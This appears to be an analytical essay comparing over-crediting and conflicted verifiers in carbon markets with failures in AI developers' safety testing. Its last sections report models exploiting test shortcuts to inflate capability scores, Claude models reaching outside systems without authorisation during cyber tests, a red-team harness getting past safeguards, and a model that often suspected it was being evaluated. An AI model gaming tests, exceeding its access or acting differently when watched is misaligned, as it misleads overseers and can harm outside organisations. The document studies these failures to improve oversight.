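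Projects can still be over-credited. Their owners choose the figure for carbon stored per hectare and monitor how much forest the project loses. A ten-year average overstates the risk of deforestation wherever deforestation is already falling. The risk maps may also miss legal protection, so a well-guarded reserve next to cleared land could earn credits for forest that was already safe.

West and colleagues favour updating baselines over time, using deforestation in control areas. This would pick up a general fall in deforestation that a fixed forecast misses. They acknowledge that suitable control areas may not exist or may run out during a long project, and that someone could deliberately damage those areas to make a project look better.

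The change is also slow. Verra's *Activity Data Availability* (2026) shows that by May 2026 final data were available for nine of the more than 90 jurisdictions that need them. All 97 existing projects of this type must switch at their first verification after the maps for their area have been available for six months, but owners who request verification before then can use the old baseline once more. Calyx Global found that several had done so. Only three of five Peruvian projects seeking verification will use the new maps, and probably none of four in the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia will. As of April 2026, Verra had not issued any credits under the new rules.

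### Cookstoves that saved less wood than claimed

Cookstove projects give households more efficient stoves and claim credits for the wood or charcoal the stoves save. The project owner estimates how many households use the new stove, how often, and how much fuel it saves. The owner also estimates what share of the wood is non-renewable (cut faster than it grows back), because regrowing trees reabsorb the carbon from the rest.

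In *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies*, Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya (2024) compared the assumptions behind five sets of cookstove crediting rules with published research and their own analysis. They recalculated the emission reductions from 51 projects and found that only about 11% of the claimed reductions were real, so the projects had received roughly nine times as many credits as they should have.

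No single assumption was wrong by nearly that much. According to CFP Energy (2024), a commercial firm broadly favourable to clean cooking projects, the study attributes a factor of 1.7 to the share of non-renewable wood, 1.5 to the conversion between firewood and charcoal, and 1.4 each to how many households adopted the stoves and how much they used them. A project with all four errors would overstate its effect about fivefold (1.7 × 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.4). An outside reviewer who checked the inputs separately might consider each one a little generous and still miss the size of the total error.

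Cookstove project owners often learn about stove use by asking recipients, who may say what they think the owners want to hear. Credits overstated savings much less where rules let owners measure fuel use directly. Those issued under Gold Standard's rules for metered stoves overstated savings by a factor of 1.5.

Gold Standard (2024) disputes the findings, calling the research flawed and saying that it "did not find actual over-estimation". The objection has some merit, because the researchers mostly replaced the project owners' figures with values from the literature and did not measure the stoves themselves. CFP Energy describes the replacement values as conservative, which would make the over-crediting look larger than it was. But a field trial also suggests over-crediting. Aung and colleagues, whose work Probst and colleagues review, randomly gave new stoves to 96 of 187 households in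 a UN-approved project in India. They found no significant difference in wood use between the two groups, and 40% of the households with new stoves also kept using their old ones.

Roth, Masera and colleagues (2024), who work on cookstove projects, agree in *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting* that many projects claim too many credits, but they object to remedies that would exclude the poorest households. Relying only on the metered rules might exclude those households, because the rules credit the cleanest stoves.

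Certifiers have since tightened several sets of rules. RMI, an energy research organisation, says that one set from Verra and two from Gold Standard have earned a quality label from an industry oversight council, though it warns that projects outside the label's requirements may still overstate the share of non-renewable wood. Verra (2026) issued its first labelled cookstove credits in February, to a project in Nigeria. The first credits from the Paris Agreement's new crediting scheme, issued for a cookstove project in Myanmar, are also disputed. Global Forest Coalition's *Civil society groups call for suspension of first-ever Article 6.4 carbon credits* (2026) reports that more than 130 organisations want the UN to suspend them, partly over doubts about verification.

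### Waste gas that plants made in order to destroy it

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas with a strong warming effect. They have little reason to destroy it unless they are legally required or paid to, so credits for destroying it do prevent emissions. But the credits were so valuable that a factory could profit by producing extra gas to destroy.

Probst and colleagues draw on two studies of this problem. Schneider examined 19 HFC-23 projects in the CDM, two of which had periods when the rules barred them from claiming credits. Both plants produced less waste gas in those periods. Schneider and Kollmuss found that Russian plants in a related UN scheme abruptly produced more waste gas when doing so began to earn them more credits. The increase was larger for SF6, another potent greenhouse gas. At the two SF6 projects, waste gas reached up to 85 times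 the level expected from the IPCC's default values.

Probst's team estimated the real share of credits by dividing the gas a plant would probably have produced without credits by the gas it did produce. The share was 68% for HFC-23 and 16% for SF6. For example, a plant that would have produced 68 tonnes of waste gas without credits might produce and destroy 100. Its meters would correctly record 100 tonnes destroyed, but only 68 tonnes of emissions would have been prevented, and buyers could use the credits for the other 32 to justify emissions elsewhere.

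Forest owners could influence the forecast, whereas plant operators could change the physical quantity that inspectors measured, so even a perfect meter would have recorded the inflated amount. The CDM's Executive Board rewrote the rules to remove the incentive to inflate it, but most plants never used the new rules because demand for their credits had collapsed.

### Less than a sixth of credits were real

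Probst and colleagues combined the evidence across project types. They kept only studies that compared projects with a credible alternative, such as a control group, the same plant in an earlier period, or values from published research. This left 14 studies of 2,346 carbon projects and 51 studies of similar work done without issuing credits.

For each project, the team divided the reductions that the studies supported by the credits issued. It then averaged these ratios within each project type, giving more weight to projects with more credits.

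| Project type | Share of credits that were real | Evidence behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 destruction | 68% | Two studies of a handful of plants |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Three studies of 48 projects |
| SF6 destruction | 16% | One study of two projects in Russia |
| Cookstoves | 11% | Two studies of 52 projects |
| Wind power in China | No significant effect, counted as 0% | One study of 1,494 credited projects |
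| Improved forest management in the US | No significant effect, counted as 0% | Two studies of 106 projects |

The team concluded that 812 million of the 972 million credits it analyzed probably did not represent real reductions. It estimates that less than 16% did, although these rounded totals give a slightly higher percentage.

The wind farms generated clean electricity, but credits brought in little money compared with electricity sales, so they rarely determined whether anyone built a wind farm. In China, the farms that received credits were not measurably less profitable than those built without them.

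The American forest projects failed because landowners could earn credits without changing anything. Improved forest management means logging less or more slowly, and California's rules often set the baseline at the average carbon stock for that type of forest in the region, so owners did not choose it. But they did choose whether to join, and the land they enrolled had already been logged less than average for decades. Economists call this adverse selection. It also matters for Verra's reform, because a regulator can set the baseline itself and still over-credit if the baseline does not fit the people who apply.

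The percentages exclude the 51 studies of work done without carbon credits. Those studies are a check on what such work can achieve, and for cookstoves they show savings that vary widely and seldom match what carbon projects claim.

The 16% estimate is less certain than it looks. The analysis covers about a fifth of all credits issued, and the team found no suitable studies of landfills, coal mines or industrial efficiency. Some of the percentages depend on very few projects. The analysis also counts every statistically insignificant effect as zero, which lowers the estimate because a study can fail to detect a real but modest cut in emissions.

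Other omissions raise the review's estimate of real reductions. It leaves out the risk that protected forest later burns or is logged, and the chance that two projects claim the same reduction. It also doesn't correct for overstated carbon stocks, although one study of 12 forest projects found that owners' figures were 23–30% above those in the scientific literature. For such reasons, Probst's team considers 812 million a lower bound on the number of credits that don't represent a real reduction.

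West, Gill-Wiehl, Haya and Schneider, among others, helped write the review and also wrote some of the studies it pools, so it is not a fully independent check on their earlier work. Verra's criticisms of West's study and Gold Standard's criticisms of Gill-Wiehl's therefore also apply to parts of the review. If both certifiers were right, the forest and cookstove percentages would rise, but the results for wind farms and American forests would not change.

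The gap is far too large for the CDM panel's table to have corrected, even with generous allowance for these doubts. The table's smallest multiplier, 0.836, would have left 83.6 credits out of 100, whereas the review supports about 16. The formula for the national inventory factors would give a multiplier of 0.16 only if the uncertainty were around ±20,000%. Random error could not plausibly be that large, so a regulator who relied on such a formula would never have made a deduction of that size.

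### Why one average discount fails

A regulator could replace 0.836 with a multiplier based on the evidence. Suppose two project types each claim 100 credits, and 68 of the first type's credits are real but none of the second's are. On average, 34% of the credits are real, so the regulator multiplies every claim by 0.34.

| | Credits claimed | Real reductions | Credits after the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
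| Sound type | 100 | 68 | 34 |
| Empty type | 100 | 0 | 34 |
| Total | 200 | 68 | 68 |

The total is now right, but the sound type gets half the credits it earned and the empty type gets 34 credits for nothing. If credits sell for €10 and it costs the sound type €6 to prevent each tonne, its owners spend €408 and receive €340, so they will leave. The empty type costs its owners almost nothing beyond paperwork, so they stay. The scheme then issues 34 credits with no reductions behind them, and the multiplier, which was right on average, is too high for every remaining project.

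Similarly, if an AI regulator marked down every developer's safeguard results by the same percentage, developers who tested carefully would look worse than they were, and those who tested carelessly might still look too good.

Separate multipliers for each type, 0.68 and 0, would solve the problem in the example, but real projects within a type also differ. A multiplier of 0.25 for avoided deforestation would heavily penalise the 19% of projects that met their targets in Tang and colleagues' study, and would still reward those that lost more forest than their controls. The regulator could set a multiplier for each project instead, but the weak agreement between studies of the same 26 forest projects suggests that many of those multipliers would be wrong.

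Owners who control their claims can also offset a discount by inflating them. The chemical plant, for example, would have produced 68 tonnes of waste gas but produces 100. If the regulator multiplies its claim by 0.68, the plant can raise production to 147 tonnes and still collect about 100 credits. The real reduction is still 68 tonnes, so the correct multiplier has fallen to 0.46. A forest owner could inflate a claim by choosing a reference region with faster deforestation. A multiplier estimated from past claims works only if owners keep making claims the same way after they learn about it.

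Wunder suggests in the CIFOR article that independent institutions set the baselines and that buyers look for credits based on reductions observed afterwards. Probst and colleagues add that schemes could admit only the types of project that credits are likely to make possible. Verra and Gold Standard have already excluded wind power in most countries. Newer schemes such as the Global Carbon Council still accept it, so a project owner rejected by one certifier can apply to another.

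## Carbon verifiers paid by the projects they check

Outside firms had checked and approved the over-credited projects before they received any credits. A regulator might reasonably apply a smaller discount to an AI developer's results if someone else has checked them, so it matters why these checks failed to prevent so much over-crediting.

### What a verifier may question

A verifier reads a project's documents, visits the site, and checks the owner's data and calculations. The CDM's Executive Board accredits the scheme's verifiers on the advice of a specialist panel. Verra, another certifier, explains in *Beyond the Headlines*, its July 2025 reply to critics, that it accepts only firms accredited by members of the International Accreditation Forum, a global association, and that its own staff review every audit. In both schemes, the project owner normally chooses a verifier from the approved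 firms and pays its fee.

The verifier mainly checks whether the project followed its methodology. Danny Cullenward, a climate economist and lawyer, told the news outlet Drilled that nobody asks the verifier to judge independently whether the owner's claims make sense. He said verification is "effectively window dressing" if the methodology is weak.

In the earlier forest example, a verifier would check that the chosen reference region met the criteria, that satellite images supported its deforestation rate, and that the arithmetic was right. The project could pass all three checks even if it chose the region that yielded 16 times as many credits. Much of the over-crediting in forest projects passed verification this way, as did the credits for extra waste gas at chemical plants.

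Verifiers could have challenged other errors. Many rules call for judgment, such as whether an assumption is reasonable, and Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), counted more than 100 judgments in a single audit. Some evidence is also plainly thin. Drilled's reporter found a verified Indian project that claimed to have distributed 700,000 to 800,000 light bulbs but listed only about 20 interviews with users. The file for a cookstove project contained user agreements from an earlier project because the owner had not yet distributed the stoves.

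Certifiers and verifiers describe the auditor's job differently to different audiences. Verra told its critics that the job is to determine whether a project has credibly followed the rules. But it has also claimed that auditors "ensure that a project's climate impacts are real", according to a response by Giles and the law professor Cary Coglianese, reprinted in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*. The verifiers' trade association says that whoever runs the scheme is responsible for the integrity of its credits. A buyer could therefore believe that someone had checked whether the reductions were real when nobody had accepted that task.

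### The UN suspends its largest verifiers

In November 2008 the CDM's Executive Board sent inspectors to the Oslo office of the Norwegian firm DNV. DNV had validated close to half of all registered projects, according to SWZ Maritime's *DNV's CDM accreditation reinstated* (2009).

The CDM Executive Board's *List of non-conformities of DNV* records five faults. DNV had not analysed what expertise each technical area required. It had not followed its own plan for internal audits, and its managers had not properly followed up on the problems found in those audits. In a sample of five projects, the inspectors could not find evidence that the named industry experts had contributed. They also found that an unqualified person had approved a verification.

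The Board suspended DNV, then reinstated it in February 2009. During the suspension, DNV could keep working on existing projects but could not submit any for registration or request credits. At the meeting where it reinstated DNV, the Board also rejected five projects. DNV had audited all five, according to River Resource Hub's *DNV's Accreditation Reinstated*.

The Board suspended the British arm of SGS in September 2009. According to Recharge's *SGS hopes to make quick return to CDM market* (2009), SGS had verified almost half of the scheme's emission cuts. The case began when the Board noticed that information about one project did not match what it had received earlier. The CDM Executive Board's *SGS United Kingdom Ltd. Details of Non-Conformities and Identified Corrective Actions* lists six faults. SGS's internal reviewers had missed the inconsistency, as well as gaps in draft reports.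 The firm had also approved staff as technical experts mainly because they had taken part in earlier audits, although the rules required experience working in the field.

These were serious failings, but they concerned records, staffing and internal review. The Board did not compare the credits with real reductions, and it did not think the inconsistency at SGS had affected the number of credits already issued. SGS responded by revising its procedures, introducing new forms and reassessing its staff, but a verifier could do all of that and still approve an inflated baseline.

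A third case, in March 2010, was more closely related to the problem of who pays the verifier. Inspectors found that the German firm TÜV SÜD had given some projects a favourable opinion even though it doubted that they were additional (that is, that they needed credits to go ahead). The CDM Executive Board's *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the Suspension* concludes that this cast doubt on the firm's ability to give a sound opinion free from "undue pressure". The Board suspended TÜV SÜD and gave it six months to correct the problems or lose its accreditation.

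The suspensions had limited effect. The Board had reinstated both DNV and SGS by the time it suspended TÜV SÜD. An analyst quoted in Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors* expected little immediate effect on prices, because the UN had such a backlog that other firms' credits would replace TÜV SÜD's. The Board had adopted a policy in September 2009 to deal with verifiers' failures more systematically, but its CDM Accreditation Panel was also trying to relieve a shortage of verifiers. The scheme depended on two firms for so much of its checking that it could not easily do without either for long.

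Verifiers' work did not clearly improve either. Carbon Market Watch's *TÜV SÜD in the spotlight despite suspension* (2010) reports a July 2010 rating in which the best firm received a D and the worst an F. DNV's score had fallen since May 2009, while SGS's had risen. When the Board held up a project that a verifier had approved, the usual reason was a disagreement about additionality. In *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?* (2016), Cames, Harthan and colleagues judged that 85% of the CDM projects they covered were unlikely to deliver reductions that were both additional and not overstated.

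### Are a few careless firms to blame?

In the *Science* editorial *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, Giles and Coglianese (2025) argue that the fault lies in how the market pays its verifiers. Their longer report examines 95 forest, rice and cookstove projects registered with Verra. Verra or published research had already identified all of them as seriously over-credited, and Giles and Coglianese wanted to know whether a handful of bad firms had approved them.

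They found that 21 of 33 verifiers (64%) had taken part in at least one of 305 audits of these 95 projects. Verra objects that four firms did most of the validations with known problems, and that the 95 projects are less than 4% of its total. Both claims may be true, since 21 firms could each have approved a bad project while four of them approved most of the bad projects.

The 64% figure is a poor measure of how good a typical verifier is. A firm that wrongly approved one project in 20 would have a 64% chance of making at least one such mistake in 20 audits. The sample also contains only failures, so it cannot show how many inflated claims verifiers stopped. Giles and Coglianese say the sample is not representative, but it does show that the failures went well beyond a few firms, which is what they set out to test.

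Their argument about incentives is stronger. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, Giles says that a verifier who rejected 80% of a project's credits would probably never find work again. She argues that no amount of supervision can compete with that threat. She and Coglianese also describe experiments in which auditors who only imagined working for a seller leaned towards the seller's view. In another experiment, having to explain their reasoning to a panel made auditors' bias worse. Honest verifiers could therefore approve too many credits without realising it.

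Verra also has an interest in the outcome, because its fees rise with the number of credits. It has nevertheless suspended four verifiers over 37 rice projects, and in 2024 it introduced a scorecard for verifiers' performance. It argues that the party seeking certification pays for the audit in almost every industry, and that no one else would.

Others have since taken up the criticism. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) concludes that financial ties between market participants undermine the credibility of audits. Shortell, Goodson and colleagues (2026), in *Which Agency Should Regulate Carbon Credits in the US?*, say more cautiously that the incentives of owners, certifiers and verifiers "may subtly encourage" inflated claims. Project owners still hire and pay verifiers under the Paris Agreement's new crediting scheme, though the scheme's supervisory body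 told Drilled that it screens verifiers for conflicts of interest and monitors them afterwards.

None of this work compares verifiers paid by owners with similar verifiers paid by someone else, so it cannot show how much the source of payment matters. Researchers have made such a comparison for pollution audits.

### A randomised experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, set up a system of private audits for heavily polluting plants because public inspections seemed to be failing. Auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But the plants chose and paid their own auditors. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit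 of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. With fees that low, many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator. The test covered all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit by a private firm. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left 240 in the old one.

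In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, enough to cover the work. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings in unannounced visits called back-checks, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

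Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the old system without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a false figure would pass without looking suspiciously good.

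| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Only about 70% of plants in each group submitted an audit in a given year, so differences in who reported could have affected the result. When the researchers adjusted for this, the drop was 19 points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the change.

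Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of plants in the old system. The fall came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system raise the estimate, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

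The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. Duflo and colleagues suggest that this reflects how the regulator used its penalties, which gave plants slightly over the limit little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

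The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, higher fees and back-checks together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. They began paying auditors for accuracy a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported immediately rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This suggests that paying for accuracy had its own effect, but the change applied to every plant in the new system at the same time, so something else could have caused the rise.

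Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to work only together. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and audit as they had before, and a reputation for leniency would still win them business if they weren't randomly assigned. The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors and back-checkers might begin to collude over a longer period.

### The case for keeping private verifiers

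The Gujarat results are partly a defence of private auditors, since the same firms reported far more honestly once their terms of work changed. Even under the usual terms, a verifier can catch missing records, faulty meters and arithmetic mistakes. These checks have clear right answers, and an owner can often correct the errors without losing many credits, so the verifier risks little by pointing them out. It is hard to say how many errors verifiers catch, because researchers have mostly studied flawed projects that verifiers approved. Verra says its own reviews of audits frequently find problems, leading it to refuse credits or revise their number.

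Public regulators would also struggle to do all this work themselves. Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants. Verra has more than 2,500 projects, some in remote forest, across 125 countries.

### Comparing the remedies

Random assignment stops an owner from choosing a lenient verifier. The credit rating firm Renoster proposed it for Verra in 2024, along with payment from a global fund and bonuses for finding over-claimed credits. According to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), Verra replied that random assignment would be complicated and that using a verifier from outside the region could double the cost of an audit, and it decided against the changes.

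Fees nearly doubled in Gujarat too, but the old price there had been too low to pay for honest work. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the total cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cutting pollution, and the benefits at $7,300. Carbon audits may not be underpriced. A certifier could limit the extra cost by drawing at random only from verifiers who already work in the region, if there are enough of them.

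Central payment prevents an owner from making the fee depend on the result. But it achieves little if the owner still picks the verifier, because lenient firms will keep getting work. Isometric, a private carbon registry, addresses both problems by selecting the verifier itself and paying it with money from credit buyers. Buyers want credits that will survive scrutiny, but they also benefit when credits are plentiful and cheap. Giles told Drilled that Isometric's approach matters less as a solution than as an admission by insiders that the conflict is real.

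Renoster's proposed bonus would give verifiers a reason to report over-claiming where there was none. Gujarat's bonus was safer because it rewarded agreement with a second measurement.

Back-checks only work on things that can be measured twice. A second team can retest a plant's waste water or recount the stoves in a village, but it cannot observe what would have happened without a carbon project. If it applied the same methodology to the landfill in the earlier example, it would get the same inflated baseline, and the matching results would wrongly suggest that the baseline was accurate.

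Liability makes a bad approval more costly, but only if someone discovers it and can prove fault. Gujarat's auditors already risked losing their certification, and many misreported anyway. A carbon verifier who correctly applied a generous methodology would also have a good defence.

Shortell and colleagues suggest making the emission reductions themselves legally enforceable, as US law already does for offsets of some air pollutants. Under that law, the EPA, the state or private parties can take action against a source that fails to deliver a promised reduction, so the liability falls on the party that sold it. But no US federal agency can currently regulate carbon credits directly, so the proposal would require an act of Congress.

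When a public body inspects projects directly, the project owner is no longer the paying client, and the public body could also have the power to question the methodology. Shortell and colleagues consider the EPA and the Department of Energy the strongest candidates to regulate credits in the US. They reject the Department of Agriculture because part of its mission is to bring investment to rural areas, which would align its interests with those of landowners who sell credits. Public inspectors can therefore have conflicts of interest too, and Gujarat turned to private auditors because public inspection had been disappointing.

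The Gujarat package has the best evidence behind it for anything that can be measured again. It also needs relatively few public staff, since private auditors do most of the work and an agency only has to assign them, pay them and repeat a sample of their readings. But it would not repair a bad methodology, and as Probst told Mongabay, "Even if you fix the audits, you still often have flawed methodologies." Fixing those takes someone who can reject a methodology and has no financial interest in how many credits it produces. Verifiers lack the authority to do so, and a certifier that earns a fee on each credit makes more money when more credits are issued.

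## Where AI developers' own tests go wrong

An outside tester of an AI model can repeat a developer's error instead of exposing it, just as a carbon verifier can when applying the project owner's methodology. The value of an outside result therefore depends on what causes the error. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 points to four causes: under-elicitation, selective or shifting reporting, gaps in coverage, and evaluation awareness.

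### Too little effort to draw out what a model can do

A model's score depends partly on its harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules that let it work through a long task. It also depends on the budget, which evaluators usually count in tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes).

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that raising the token budget in these tests from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the largest budget. A gain of that size would raise a score of 40% to about 64%, so whether a model crossed a 50% threshold would depend on the token budget the tester chose.

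The harness can also affect test results. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own cyber ranges when the harness kept the relevant parts of earlier work available as the task grew longer. An evaluator whose harness lacked that feature would have underestimated the model.

Poor tools can also make tests that involve people understate a model's ability. Anthropic had expert teams work on biology scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.2, and graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But the system card, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also reports "significant operational issues" with products and tools, which did not necessarily reflect the model's ability. Better tools might have raised the estimate, though the size of the effect is unknown.

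Under-elicitation biases capability scores downward, so running the cyber test many more times at 10 million tokens would not show what a well-funded attacker could get from the model.

The equivalent mistake in a safeguard test is to use a weak attack, which makes the protections look stronger than they are. UK AISI's experts built their own harness to attack GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards and obtained forbidden content across the malicious queries OpenAI supplied. A test using simpler prompts could have missed this. OpenAI says testers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that attackers have more resources than they really do.

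Outside testers share this bias, often to a greater degree. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs and the pace of development are making it harder for evaluators to keep up. If an outside tester's capability score is lower than the developer's, the most likely reason may be that the tester had less time or money. OpenAI now gives outside testers advice on elicitation and asks them to run at least one baseline through Codex, its coding agent. This should improve their tests, but it also makes their methods more like OpenAI's.

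Other errors make models look too capable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a person would need. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and excluding those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours. A regulator who always adjusted capability scores upward would have made the original error worse.

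### Results and promises that change between releases

Developers also choose which results to report and how to calculate them. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 software problems, but Anthropic's score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered 489 of them, and OpenAI used a subset of 477 from o3-mini onwards. These omissions can change a score only slightly. If a model scored 70% on the included problems and would have failed all the others, its score on all 500 would be 1.5 percentage points lower than its score on Anthropic's subset and 3.2 points lower than its score on OpenAI's.

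Anthropic also changed its method between releases. It turned the model's reasoning off for Claude 4 and on again for Opus 4.6, and it averaged results over 5 trials, then 25, then 5. The number of trials affects only the random error, but turning reasoning on can change the score itself, so part of a rise between releases may come from the method. SWE-bench measures coding skill, but a developer could change a safety test in the same ways.

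Dropping whole runs can distort the result more. If a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points, a developer who ran the test five times and reported only the lowest score would understate the average by about 3.5 points. With 25 runs, the gap would grow to about 6 points, because more runs give more chances of an unusually low score. If the developer averaged all the runs instead, the extra runs would make the estimate more accurate. Developers may have innocent reasons to discard a run, such as a technical fault, but an outsider who sees only the final figure cannot tell whether they did.

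Developers sometimes change the threshold that a test result is judged against. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for help with novel weapons in its August 2026 Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people seeking such weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic concluded that its models may give significant help to the relevant people but do not meet the new threshold, though the same evidence might have met the old one.

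Readers could at least learn of that change from the report. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) examined how often readers can learn of changes to developers' safety frameworks, the documents that set thresholds and commit developers to particular tests and responses. Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how binding it was.

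Zhu then read each developer's account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. Zhu counted a change as silent unless a reader of that account would learn both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. xAI had published no account for four of the pairs. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes.

| Type of change | Material changes | Silent | Share silent |
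|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 130 | 70% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 28 | 52% |
| New commitment | 151 | 94 | 62% |
| Total | 392 | 252 | 64% |

For 134 of the silent changes, the account mentioned the commitment or the general kind of commitment, but not what had happened to it. Only 118 changes (30%) were not mentioned at all.

Across all twelve pairs of old and new frameworks, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Google DeepMind, for instance, had set a threshold for AI that speeds up research substantially, such as by doubling its pace. The new version dropped the doubling example, while the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

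The 64% figure leaves out five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit, so it describes only revisions without one. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. Claude models did the independent checks, and some of the frameworks they coded were from Anthropic, their own developer. On a sample of 50 commitments, the silent share was 52% and 55% under two of these models' coding, compared with 58% under Zhu's. Counting changed sections instead of individual commitments lowers the overall figure to 49%. The study offers no evidence of motive, and some weaker commitments may reflect better judgment than the ones they replaced.

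These errors tend to make evaluations too lenient, and outside testers avoid only some of them. An outsider who reruns a test can report every run and keep the method fixed. But if they compare the result with the developer's current framework, they adopt any threshold the developer has changed. A regulator can easily catch such changes by keeping old versions of the framework and comparing them. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it makes the framework stricter or more lenient. California's law and the EU's Code of Practice both require some account of revisions, but neither requires such a list.

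### Places the safeguards did not cover

Safeguard tests usually measure how well a protection works where it is running. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its most important protections, the classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers about biological weapons. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, these programs did not cover its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk with models and rate their responses. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

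A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what happened. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from exercises in which people tried to get harmful answers.

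Staff read those 62 transcripts and 30 others from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either harmful or legitimate purposes. Anthropic thinks it is very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That conclusion depends on how well one Anthropic model searched the transcripts of other Anthropic models.

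Anthropic still raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". Its February report had not considered the feedback platforms at all. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the later report for cybersecurity readers, notes that the correction applies to chemical and biological weapons that already exist. Anthropic also now considers other undiscovered gaps more likely.

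A gap like this biases the result, and improving the classifier test would not reveal it. Suppose classifiers block 99% of harmful requests wherever they run, but 10% of harmful requests arrive through a channel without them. The real blocking rate is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. This kind of gap can only make the reported rate too high, because the test leaves out failures in the uncovered channel.

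Anthropic's searches for past incidents also had a gap. In July 2026 it disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access, so that search could have missed incidents in transcripts it had wrongly ruled out.

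Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that that search missed some transcripts. The original count of three incidents was accurate for the transcripts searched, but staff found the missing ones in August while gathering files to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

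Most outsiders would also miss this kind of error. A tester using Anthropic's public products would have found the classifiers working normally. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on the developer's written account, and a reviewer who does that cannot easily discover something the developer has not noticed. Someone who can inspect the systems and raw records has a better chance of finding it. Even asking for records can help, since Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing to show its files to an outsider.

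### Models that suspect a test

UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, as part of the work behind the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*, 2026), the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. UK AISI's accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

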